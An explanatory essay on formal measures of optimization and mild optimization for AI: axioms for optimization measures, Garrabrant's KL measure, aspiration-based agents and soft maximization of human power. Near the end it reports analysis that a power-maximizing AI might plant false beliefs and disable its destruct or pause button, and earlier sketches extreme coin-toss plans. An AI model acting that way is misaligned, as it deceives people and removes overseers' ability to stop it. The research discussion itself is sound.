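Most of the definitions so far began with a formula or a picture, and people found the flaws afterwards. In May 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel reviewed the existing proposals in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and were satisfied with none of them. In August they instead began by writing down the properties that a good measure should have, then worked out which formulas have them all.

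MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took Claude Shannon's theory of information as their model. Shannon turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity that could be measured in bits for any kind of message. In his theory, an event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits of information, and the entropy of a source is the average number of bits per event. Shannon started from a probability distribution, and they hoped that someone could start from a utility function instead and get an equally useful theory of optimization.

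### Seven conditions

They assume a finite list of outcomes. A measure takes three inputs and returns one number, OP(p, a, u). Here p is the base distribution, a is the achieved distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes when the agent acts, and u is the utility function. Six of the conditions are exact:

- Continuity: a small change in p, a or u changes the score only a little.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
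- Translation invariance: adding the same constant to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- Zero for no change: if a and p have the same expected utility, the score is zero.
- Strict monotonicity: if one achieved distribution has a higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
- Linearity: if the agent tosses a coin to choose between two achieved distributions, its score is the average of their two scores, and likewise for a biased coin.

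The analogy with Shannon entropy depends on linearity. Linearity holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and a distribution's score is the average of these scores, just as entropy is an average over events.

The seventh condition, which is informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if a strange detail, such as an outcome that never happens, can distort it. It is interesting if it leads to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly. They considered this condition the most important and the hardest to make exact.

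The conditions can hold together only if continuity excludes constant utility functions. Suppose we shrink u towards zero by multiplying it by smaller and smaller positive numbers. Scale invariance keeps the score fixed. But when every utility is zero, a and p have the same expected utility, so the score must be zero. If continuity held there too, every score would be zero, and strict monotonicity would fail. The exception matters little, since an agent with a constant utility function has no preferences.

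### What the exact conditions leave

Proposition 1, their main result, is that a measure meets the six exact conditions only if it has the form

OP(p, a, u) = ( E_a[u] − E_p[u] ) / k(p, u)

Here E_a[u] is the expected utility that the agent achieves and E_p[u] is the expected utility of the base. The positive number k is a unit of measurement that doubles when all the utilities double and doesn't change when we add a constant to them.

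The proof uses s(x), the score of getting outcome x for certain. Every achieved distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so by linearity its score is the average of s. Thus s works like a utility function.

Strict monotonicity means that s ranks achieved distributions in the same order as u, and continuity extends this to ties. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only by a positive affine transformation, so s(x) = u(x)/k + c for some constants k > 0 and c.

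If the agent changes nothing, then a = p and the score must be zero, so c = −E_p[u]/k, which gives the formula. The properties of k then follow from the two invariance conditions. Conversely, any continuous k with these properties gives a measure that meets all six conditions.

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and the base distribution is uniform, so its expected utility is 7/3, or about 2.33. An agent that gets the 3 for certain gains about 0.67 over the base, and one that gets the 4 for certain gains about 1.67. Every measure that meets the six conditions therefore gives the first agent exactly 40% of the second agent's score. An even gamble between 0 and 4 has an expected utility of 2, which is below the base's, so its score is negative.

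The measures can differ only in the unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes as their example. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested two other units. One is the standard deviation of utility under the base distribution, about 1.70 in the example, which gives the guaranteed utility of 3 a score of 0.39. The other is the gap between the best utility and the expected utility under the base distribution, so that a perfect result always scores 1 and the guaranteed 3 scores 0.4.

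All of these measures are the gain in expected utility expressed in some unit, so none is a new quantity in the way that Shannon's was. The two researchers judged this uninteresting, and Proposition 1 is an impossibility result only given that judgement. They called it "moderately strong evidence" rather than a proof, because a cleverly chosen k might still be interesting.

The unit matters when comparing agents with different goals. One reader doubted that any unit could make such comparisons fair. The reader asked whether a measure should give two identical agents the same rating when one has an easy task and the other an impossible one, or rate the first higher because it succeeds. The reply was that the first probably does more optimization. Such comparisons may be unfair, but a score for a single goal should not depend on how that goal's utilities are scaled.

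### How the earlier proposals fare

The 2008 measure gives an outcome a higher score the less likely the base distribution is to produce one at least as good. To score a distribution, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average the scores of its outcomes. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and the base distribution is uniform, they score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. This average violates strict monotonicity, because an even gamble between 0 and 4 scores 0.79 bits and a certain 3 scores only 0.58, although the gamble has the lower expected utility (2 instead of 3).

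The base itself averages 0.72 bits, so an agent that gets the 3 for certain scores less than it would by changing nothing, even though it raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3. Continuity fails too. A certain 4 still scores 1.58 bits if the middle utility rises from 3 to 3.99, but only 0.58 bits once the middle utility reaches 4.

It is a little unfair to fault a measure that uses only rankings for ignoring the sizes of utilities. Yudkowsky's own variant in *Measuring Optimization Power* ranks plans by expected utility, so it would never place the gamble above the certain 3.

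MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried in May to repair the 2008 measure by weighting outcomes by their utility. Let w be the lowest utility on the list. The utility-weighted variant is

bits = −log₂( Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − w) over outcomes x′ at least as good as x / Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − w) over all outcomes )

The variant uses the share of the base's expected utility, with utility measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For a certain outcome of utility 4, the share is 4/7, which gives 0.81 bits. For a certain outcome of utility 3, the share is 7/7, because the worst outcome contributes nothing, and the score is zero. The second best of any three outcomes with distinct utilities also scores zero. The variant was meant to score a second-best outcome higher when it is nearly as good as the best, so it fails on the example that motivated it.

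The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome worth −96 raises the score of a guaranteed 4 from 0.81 bits to 1.56, and that of a guaranteed 3 from zero to 0.57. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the scores rise towards those of the 2008 measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gets the direction wrong, warning that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability makes the score arbitrarily low. Its objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't double anyone's score. A reader proposed measuring up from the base's expected utility instead of from the worst outcome, but then the denominator is always zero.

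An older proposal, Altair's *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), comes close to meeting all six conditions. Altair wanted to measure optimization at an instant, from the rate at which expected utility changes. The score should be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant positive score to produce exponential growth, because he thought optimizers naturally use their gains to improve themselves.

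The rate of change of expected utility, EU′, fails the growth requirement on its own. Dividing it by expected utility, EU, meets the requirement but gives the wrong sign when EU is negative. For example, an agent whose expected utility is −10 and falling at a rate of 2 would score +0.2. Altair tentatively settled on EU′/|EU|.

For a base and an achieved distribution, this becomes (E_a[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|, which looks just like the formula in Proposition 1. But adding a constant to every utility changes its unit. In the example, a guaranteed utility of 3 scores 0.29. If we add 100 to every utility, the same outcome scores less than 0.01. If we instead subtract 7/3, the base's expected utility becomes zero and the score is undefined.

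Altair noticed this dependence and argued that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources and can do nothing. A commenter answered that this confuses the value of the present state with the means of improving later ones. The commenter also rejected the growth requirement, arguing that exponential growth should come from *increasing* optimization power. Another commenter suggested dividing by a standard deviation, eleven years before Proposition 1. This solves the translation problem and gives one of the measures that the proposition allows.

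### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, suggested a measure that gives up linearity. It starts from disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance of the base that would produce a result at least as good as the agent's. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

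OP(p, a, u) = the minimum of KL(p‖q) over all distributions q with E_q[u] ≥ E_a[u]

Suppose a parcel arrives half the time under the base, and an agent raises this to three-quarters. With only two outcomes, the closest distribution that does as well is the one the agent achieved, and the score is

½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.21 bits

The minimum matters when an agent changes things that don't affect its goal. Suppose a red van and a blue van each deliver the parcel a quarter of the time under the base distribution p. The agent stops using the blue van and delivers with the red one three-quarters of the time. KL(p‖a) is infinite, because blue-van deliveries happen under p and never under a. But the parcel would arrive just as often under a smaller disturbance, in which each van delivers three-eighths of the time. The score is therefore still 0.21 bits, and it excludes the rest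 of the disturbance, which doesn't make delivery more likely.

Linearity fails on the same numbers. Raising the chance of arrival to 5/8 scores 0.05 bits, and raising it to 7/8 scores 0.60. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between these two results, the parcel arrives three-quarters of the time. Linearity requires this agent to score the average, 0.32 bits, but it scores 0.21.

For outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the distribution closest to uniform with an expected value of 3 has probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It takes half the probability of the worst outcome and shifts that probability to the best outcome. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.14 bits.

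Statisticians call the same quantity KL_inf. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (Shekhar and Agrawal, 2026) proves formulas that replace the search over distributions with a much simpler one. If m is the expected utility to match, the score is the largest value of E_p[ log(1 − λ(u − m)) ] over all λ for which 1 − λ(u − m) is never negative. In the example, the best λ is 1/3.

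The statistical use also gives the score a concrete meaning. Suppose somebody watches outcomes drawn from the base and wants to establish that its expected utility isn't 3, with at most a 1% chance of concluding this if it is 3. On average, they need at least ln(100) divided by the score in nats, or about 48 draws here. A low score means that the base is hard to tell apart from a distribution that does as well as the agent.

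Garrabrant's measure could help limit an AI, because a cap on it would stop an agent from chasing the last fraction of a percent. In the delivery example, with a base that succeeds half the time, the one-van plan has a 0.96 chance of success and scores 1.4 bits. Adding a spare van gives 0.999 and 4.0 bits, and taking over the traffic lights gives 0.9999 and 5.6 bits. A cap of 2 bits would therefore rule out the last two plans. The 2008 measure averages about 1 bit for all three. The cap wouldn't stop a plan that takes over the traffic lights and still delivers only 96% of the time, since the score depends on the result, not the means.

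An agent that always gets the best outcome scores infinitely many bits if the base has any chance of doing worse, even one in a million. Impossible outcomes again affect the score. Suppose we add an outcome worth 100 that has zero probability under the base. A distribution can now match a guaranteed 3 by giving the new outcome less than 1% of the probability, and the score falls from 0.14 bits to below 0.01.

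Reversing the divergence to KL(q‖p) fixes both problems. Any distribution that gives the impossible outcome positive probability is infinitely far from the base, and a guaranteed 4 scores 1.58 bits, as it does on the 2008 measure. But this version also jumps, as the 2008 measure does, when the second-best outcome becomes as good as the best, so it lacks continuity as well as linearity.

For results worse than the base, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use a negative score. Its size is the smallest disturbance to the achieved distribution that would raise its expected utility to the base's. They concluded that the combined measure meets every exact condition except linearity, but strict monotonicity fails for losses.

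Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 2 and 4, and the base has an expected utility of 3. An agent that gets 2 for certain has to move half its probability to 4 to reach 3, so it scores −1 bit. An agent with a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 4 has a lower expected utility, 1.6, but it scores higher, at −0.40 bits, because it only has to shift those chances to 25% and 75%. The paper also mentions an alternative for agents that deliberately make things worse, which is the smallest disturbance of the *base* that would do at least as badly. This measure depends only on the expected utility the agent achieves, so it avoids this failure.

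The table applies each proposal to utilities 0, 3 and 4 with a uniform base.

| | No change from the base | Certain 3 | Even gamble between 0 and 4 | Certain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2008 measure, bits | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Utility-weighted variant, bits | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Altair's 2012 ratio | 0 | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0 | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0.98 |
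| Garrabrant's measure, bits | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 | infinite |

MacDermott later worked with Fox and other colleagues on a related question, how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. For each level of success, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take the policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour and measure how much better it predicts than a uniformly random policy. This mouse scores 0.28 bits, and one that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting policy stays the same.

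For a single decision, this score equals the smallest KL(q‖p) among policies q that do exactly as well as the mouse, where p is the uniform policy. It is Garrabrant's idea with the divergence reversed and a uniform base. The uniform base makes the score subject to the relisting problem, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change when somebody describes a decision in finer detail. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the score measures how well the goal explains the behaviour rather than how well the mouse achieves it.

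### Objections to the conditions

A reader of the August results questioned both strict monotonicity and the rule that no change scores zero. Someone who wants a high income could get a menial job, or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives the robbery a lower score, but it is unclear why the robbery should count as less optimization.

The reply granted that this is reasonable if optimization power is about how difficult a result is to achieve. The opposite intuition is that only *useful* optimization deserves credit, so being able to rob people isn't impressive if you neither enjoy it nor earn much from it. The reply tentatively added that a good result also hints at how many options someone had, because people usually aim for good results rather than difficult ones.

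The reader has the stronger argument when the goal is to limit AI. Every measure that meets the conditions gives a score of zero to a robbery that brings in exactly what the robber would have earned anyway, and to a plan that wrecks a city but leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. These measures track benefit to the agent, but people who want mild optimization also care about how the agent's actions affect everyone else.

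Another reader asked whether there was any alternative to dropping linearity. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had mentioned, but not explored, weakening it to convexity, so that a coin toss between two results could score less than the average of their scores but never more. They replied that they were unwilling to drop the invariance conditions, but thought the other two conditions on expected utility could probably be dropped if someone had an argument about what the measure is for.

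They also had doubts about the whole project. Utility functions might already be the right measure of optimization, in which case nobody needs another. The analogy with Shannon might emphasize formal similarity too much. Or Altair might be right that the measure should use only an ordering, without utilities.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, written after a 2024 research camp, argues that an ordering isn't enough, because it can't generally decide between gambles. Getting numbers requires a reference distribution, perhaps from the outcomes of a chosen reference agent. The best optimizer is then the one with the highest expected score, which amounts to maximizing a reward. *Order-theoretic optimization* accepts that comparing how *strongly* two systems optimize usually takes a probability measure or a utility function.

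### What Proposition 1 rules out

The impossibility result applies only to scores computed from a base distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function over finitely many outcomes. Any such score that meets all six exact conditions must be the gain in expected utility over the base, in some unit.

The impossibility result doesn't apply to nonlinear measures such as Garrabrant's, measures that use only rankings, or measures with other inputs, such as effort or a thermostat's response to a disturbance. It also doesn't address whether a measure needs a base distribution, because it takes p as given. Every measure in the table requires p as an input.

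In 2012, Altair couldn't say what the world would look like "in the absence of" an optimizer, particularly if the optimizer was evolution or a forest fire. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a one-gigabit network connection, the base distribution would give equal probability to all the signals it could send. This separates optimization from physical power, so a paralyzed person wouldn't count as a weaker optimizer just because no signal from the brain can raise an arm.

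Altair answered that noise is often destructive. A car with random controls swerves and hits things, while a car with no driver stands still. The commenter replied that blindly working the controls is what zero intelligence looks like, and that random output from most programs does very little. Random action and no action are both defensible bases, but they can give very different scores. If the base is a bulldozer with random controls, an AI that leaves the bulldozer parked may score highly.

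### Taking the base distribution away

If we remove p from the inputs, the condition about no change has nothing to refer to. The other five conditions still apply, and the proof of Proposition 1 gives a score of the form (E_a[u] − z)/k, where both the zero point z and the unit k now depend only on the utilities.

The worst and best outcomes are the obvious landmarks, and they need no probabilities. If getting the worst outcome for certain scores 0 and getting the best scores 1, only one formula remains:

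range share = ( E_a[u] − lowest utility ) / ( highest utility − lowest utility )

Studying sequences, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought was the most promising next step, leads to nearly the same result. If an agent moves the world from p₁ to p₂ and then to p₃, one possible condition is that the scores for the two steps add up to the score for going straight from p₁ to p₃. Together with the six conditions, this forces the unit k to be the same for every base, because the two steps start from different bases. The range of utilities is one such unit. With it, the score is the rise in range share, and p is only the agent's starting point.

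Rescaling the utilities does not change range share. Neither does the relisting trick, because it leaves the worst and best values the same. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting 3 with certainty has a range share of 0.75.

But the measure still depends on a reference, which is now the best and worst listed outcomes instead of a base distribution, so adding an outcome that no action can bring about can change the scores. If the added outcome is worth −96, the range becomes 100 and the certain 3 scores (3 + 96)/100 = 0.99. The even gamble rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and even an agent that gets the 0 for certain scores 0.96. If the added outcome is worth 100 instead, the certain 3 falls to 0.03.

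Putting utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 is still common. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) does this for non-constant utility functions in one of its models. The paper describes optimization with a prior p over world states and a power k. One of its optimizers follows the KL-penalty formula, with k in place of 1/β.

Suppose we apply this to outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, with a uniform prior and k = 10. The best outcome gets 92% of the probability. If we first add an outcome worth −96 with a negligible prior probability and standardize again, the best outcome gets only 39% at the same k. This doesn't affect Cross and colleagues' theorems, which concern what happens as k grows without bound, whatever the prior. But a limit such as "k at most 10" has no fixed meaning until we settle the worst and best outcomes.

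Range share is undefined for utility functions that have no worst value. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a forecaster whose utility is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The best possible utility is zero, but utility falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The natural repair is to use the lowest and highest expected utilities among the agent's available plans, which excludes outcomes the agent cannot bring about. Among the parcel agent's four plans, the foot-messenger plan has the lowest chance of success, 0.5, and the traffic-light plan has the highest, 0.9999. The one-van plan therefore has a range share of 0.92, and the foot-messenger plan has a range share of zero.

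But the agent could also throw the parcel in the river, a plan nobody had listed because nobody would want it. Listing it raises the one-van plan's score to 0.96 and the messenger's from zero to 0.50. A base distribution could give this plan almost no probability, so that adding it would hardly change the scores. Range share has no weights, so the plan counts in full once it is listed.

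## Agents that aim at a target value instead of a maximum

Range share locates a result between the worst and the best that an agent could achieve. A designer can also pick a point in that range and tell the agent to aim for it. In 2023, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Clément Dumas, an intern he supervised, began designing agents that work this way. Their work grew into SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize an objective.

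An agent of this kind is given an aspiration, which is a value that the expected total of some quantity should equal or an interval it should fall within. If the aspiration is 20 apples, plans that yield 15 or 25 on average both miss it, though a satisficer would accept the 25. The quantity doesn't have to be something people want more of, and an agent can have aspirations for several quantities at once. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each.

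*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests discouraging excess with a utility function that falls once the agent has collected a satisfactory amount. But that agent still maximizes, so it has a reason to keep counting its apples, just as the earlier agent had a reason to keep checking its paperclips. Giving the agent an aspiration for the *expected* number removes this reason. In the comments on *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a 2023 post by Dumas and his supervisor, a reader worried that a powerful agent would try unreasonably hard to maximize its chance of getting the right number of apples. The reply was that the agent aims only for the right average over many trials and doesn't try to maximize that chance.

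Unlike a quantilizer, an agent with an aspiration doesn't need a base distribution. *Non-maximizing policies* also argues that basing a quantilizer's goal on a single number is too restrictive for many tasks. In forum discussions, the team also argued against drawing a policy at random from the good ones. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so the draw soon becomes impractical, and unsafe ways of reaching the goal may be too common for a random draw to avoid.

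### Passing the target from one step to the next

The basic algorithm needs a model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. For a single quantity and a single target value, it works like this:

1. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can still reach from each state, and after each action.
2. Give every available action its own aspiration. This is the agent's current aspiration if that lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
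3. Choose one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one and another whose aspiration is at or above it. Pick between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the current aspiration.
4. Act, observe the next state, and put the new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's range as the old one had in the action's range.

For the last step, let E be the action's aspiration, and let Q_min and Q_max be the lowest and highest expected totals after the action. Its relative position is

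λ = (E − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

If V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest expected totals still to come from the next state, the new aspiration is

E′ = V_min + λ · (V_max − V_min)

Suppose a delivery agent has an aspiration of 6 parcels a day. In the morning it can deliver 4 parcels by van or 1 by bicycle. If it takes the van, the afternoon traffic is equally likely to be light, allowing 0 to 9 more parcels, or heavy, allowing 0 or 1. The van's range of expected totals is therefore 4 to 4 + (9 + 1)/2 = 9 parcels. If it takes the bicycle, it can deliver at most 4 more in the afternoon, so the bicycle's range is 1 to 5.

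The aspiration of 6 is within the van's range and above the bicycle's, so the agent takes the van. The aspiration's relative position in the van's range is λ = (6 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.4. In light traffic, the agent aims for 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 parcels, which it can average by delivering 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. In heavy traffic, it aims for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The two afternoon targets average 2, and the morning's 4 parcels bring the expected total to 6.

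With rescaling, the agent meets its target on average whenever its model is correct and the target was attainable at the start. Individual days can still differ a lot, from 4 parcels to 8 in this example. A simpler method would subtract the 4 parcels already delivered and aim for 2 more in any traffic. Because heavy traffic allows only 1 more, the agent would then average 5.5 parcels a day and miss its target.

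### Learning to hit a target

The first experiments tried to do this without a model. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. Dumas used neural networks for the estimates and tested the agents in three simple environments:

- a set of slot machines with noisy payouts, from which the agent chooses repeatedly;
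- a boat race on a small grid, where the agent gains 3 points for crossing an arrow in the right direction and loses 1 for any other move;
- an empty room, where the agent has to find a goal square and gets a reward only at the end.

The simplest method used the same λ at every step, where 0 means minimizing the reward and 1 means maximizing it. The average total rose in proportion to λ with the slot machines, but seemed to rise with the square of λ in the other two environments. Dumas built a small example in which the expected total is exactly 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 averages 5 out of a possible 20, not 10. A designer who sets λ at each step therefore can't tell how close to the maximum the agent will end up.

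Dumas then gave the agents a target for the whole run and compared rescaling with simple subtraction. Rescaling has a better theoretical justification, but subtraction was more stable and came closer to the targets. Rescaling depends on accurate estimates of the agent's expected total and of the lower and upper bounds, and early in training these estimates were much too low. Ordinary Q-learning can still work with poor estimates as long as the best action ranks first.

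*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports that correcting for the low estimates made the agent behave strangely with the slot machines. Although it was designed not to maximize, the agent began each episode by choosing the actions with the highest rewards, as a maximizer would, and overshot its target. Later in training, it learned to avoid rewards near the end of an episode, which brought the total back down.

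The last version learned the two bounds separately, so that designers could change the target without retraining. After 100,000 training steps, rescaling did worse than subtraction. After a million, it had caught up with subtraction on the slot machines and in the boat race. This version did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected that one network had mostly learned about standing still in a corner and the other about heading for the goal, so neither had learned enough about the states the other was trained on.

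Dumas concluded that the methods were not yet stable enough to replace maximizing ones. The tests measured how close the agents came to their targets but not whether they caused less harm along the way. The team then switched from learning to planning with a known model, where the guarantee holds and the estimates are exact.

### The attainable range as a reference

Changing the units of the quantity doesn't affect the agent's behaviour if the aspiration changes with them. But the rescaling step uses the lowest and highest attainable totals, so the agent's behaviour depends on options that nobody wants it to use.

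Suppose the agent in the delivery example can also spend the afternoon taking back up to 4 of the parcels it delivered in the morning. V_min falls from 0 to −4 in both kinds of traffic, the van's range now runs from 0 to 9, and λ rises to 2/3. In light traffic the agent aims for 4.67 parcels instead of 3.6. It still averages 6 parcels a day, but in heavy traffic it aims for −0.67, so it has to take some parcels back from people's doorsteps.

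Designers can avoid this by choosing narrower bounds. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* calculates its ranges from "reference policies", which don't have to minimize and maximize the total. If the lower reference policy leaves delivered parcels alone, the agent has no reason to aim below zero. The two reference policies then partly replace a base distribution, and somebody has to choose them.

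### Extreme plans with modest averages

Suppose the parcel agent from the earlier examples has to deliver its parcel on time with a probability of exactly 0.96. It can send one van, or it can take over the city's traffic lights 92% of the time and send the messenger on foot otherwise. Taking over the lights gives a 0.9999 chance of on-time delivery and the messenger gives 0.5, so the mixture gives 0.92 × 0.9999 + 0.08 × 0.5, or about 0.96. A target interval from 0.95 to 0.97 would rule out always taking over the traffic lights but would still permit this mixture.

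The team was aware that an agent can meet any attainable target on average by tossing a weighted coin once and then either maximizing or minimizing for the rest of the task. In their example, an AI that has to restore the pre-industrial climate might toss a coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm allows less extreme actions, but its guarantee about the average doesn't require them.

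Aspirations weaken Armstrong's argument that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer would normally overshoot the target, so becoming one is no longer an easy way to meet the goal. But an agent with a target of 9 paperclips could take a one-in-a-billion chance of building a machine that makes nine billion, and otherwise do nothing, which gives an expected total of 9. The team noted that a rule against maximizing should also forbid an agent from causing others to maximize, but considered this beyond the project's scope for now.

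*Non-maximizing policies* suggests a preference for low variance as an extra criterion, which would count against this gamble. But an agent that reduced variance as far as possible would again keep counting its apples, since each recount might make the total slightly more predictable.

### Choosing among policies with the same average

Many policies can meet the same aspiration, as with a satisficer's threshold. The team regards this as the main advantage of aspirations, because designers can use the freedom to make the agent safer. In the full algorithm, the agent may choose any available action as a candidate, using any procedure the designers like. The algorithm gives this action as much probability as it can and adds other actions to bring the average back to the target.

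One proposed safety criterion is "disordering potential", the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from a given state. An agent that keeps this low avoids positions from which a malfunction could do a lot of damage. The score has a definite formula, but it can depend on how the actions are listed, because in a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of action sequences open to the agent.

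Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks. The default policy is an ordinary base distribution. This criterion is optional, but it discourages the agent from taking over traffic lights more directly than the others do, since people delivering parcels almost never do that.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* advises against minimizing any of these scores, since that would be another form of optimization. It suggests adding them up, with weights, into a single penalty L(a) and choosing each candidate action with a probability proportional to

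e^(−β · L(a))

β sets how strongly the penalty affects the choice. At β = 0, every listed action is equally likely. The formula is the same as for a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution, so the relisting problem returns. The paper also argues that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This hope is reasonable if harmful actions make up a small part of the list, but the aspiration does not ensure that they do.

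Criteria meant to prevent extreme actions can still lead to them. In another of the team's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. With a score that penalized aspirations close to either end of the attainable range, the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. With a score that penalized large daily harvests, it picked none for four days, two on the fifth, and then had to pick six on each of the last two. The team attributed both failures to scoring only one step ahead, and turned to criteria such as disordering potential that take later steps into account.

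When critics said that aspirations wouldn't make an AI safe, the team replied that they may be necessary but aren't a complete plan, which seems right. An aspiration removes the reward for overshooting, and choosing one requires no base distribution. But it limits the average result, not how hard the agent pushes to get it, so any mildness in the agent's methods has to come from the additional criteria.

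### Softly maximizing human power

The next step brought maximization back in a weaker form. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't try to guess which goals they actually have. Their measure of one person's power, in bits, is

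W = log₂ Σ v(g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals g that the person might have, and v(g) is the probability that the person could reach g by trying. With ζ = 2, the value in the paper's experiment, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has zero bits, because the sum inside the logarithm is 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The AI then combines everyone's power, now and in the future, in a way that discourages it from taking options away from people who have few.

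This gives every action a long-term value Q(a), which is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. A maximizer would take the best action every time. The AI instead chooses with probabilities proportional to

(−Q(a))^(−β)

If β is zero, the AI chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, it approaches a maximizer. Suppose the AI has two actions, with values of −1 and −2. At β = 5, it is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to take the first action as the second, so it takes the first 97% of the time.

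Heitzig and Potham give two main reasons for keeping β finite. First, the AI needs to explore to improve its model of the world. Second, their measure might miss some subtle but important aspect of power, which full maximization could push to a very bad level. The second reason is the usual argument for mild optimization, but it doesn't determine how soft the AI should be. They set β by hand, raising it from 1 to 5 during training, and leave the effects of the parameters to future research.

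An advantage of this β over the coefficient in a KL penalty is that doubling every Q doesn't change the AI's behaviour, because the ratios between the Qs stay the same. The zero point still matters. If we subtract 10 from both values in the example, they become −11 and −12, and the AI takes the better action only 61% of the time. The measure of power fixes the zero here, but a designer using the same rule with an ordinary utility function would have to choose a zero. Changing how the actions are listed also changes the AI's behaviour.

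In the experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person trapped behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that the measure can produce helpful behaviour in a simple setting, but the experiment tested only one final value of β, so we can't tell how much the softness contributed.

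The paper also works out what the AI would do in other situations, and some of the results are worrying. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs help them reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good, and it might also disable its pause button if it considered itself helpful enough. Softness offers little protection when the wrong action scores higher on the measure. If disabling the pause button has a value of −1 and leaving it alone has a value of −1.1, an AI choosing between the two with β = 5 disables the button 62% of the time.

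## References fixed by simplicity or by the problem itself

Most of the measures so far depend on a reference that the designer has to choose. Researchers can try to keep the reference but set it by a rule instead. The rule could favour whatever is simplest to describe, or it could compute the reference from the problem that the agent faces.

### Weights from the lengths of programs

One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested the best-known neutral reference, a universal prior, in 2008. To define it, fix a general-purpose computer and write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The prior then gives x the weight

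2^(−K(x))

This weight is the probability that K(x) coin tosses spell out that program. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most one.

With these weights, the 2008 measure becomes the negative base-2 logarithm of the total weight of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Results with short descriptions therefore get low scores. Under a uniform base, writing ten million identical bits scored 9,999,999 bits. If a 100-bit program can print ten million zeros, the same result scores at most 100 bits under the new weights, which fits much better with how easy the task is.

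But K doesn't depend on how long a program runs, so the score still doesn't measure effort. Given a map, a short program can find the best route by trying every route, even if that takes centuries.

The prior is fairly robust to relisting the options. If somebody replaces "wait" with 1,024 lengths of waiting, naming one of them takes about 10 more bits than naming "wait". Each length gets roughly 1/1,024 of the old weight, so their total weight hardly differs from that of "wait". Changing coordinates changes description lengths by no more than the length of a program that converts between the two systems.

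The remaining choice is the computer, or equivalently the programming language. Suppose U and V are two languages. Anyone with a program for U can run it in V by putting an interpreter in front of it, which is a program that carries out instructions written in U. If the interpreter takes c bits, then for every x

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

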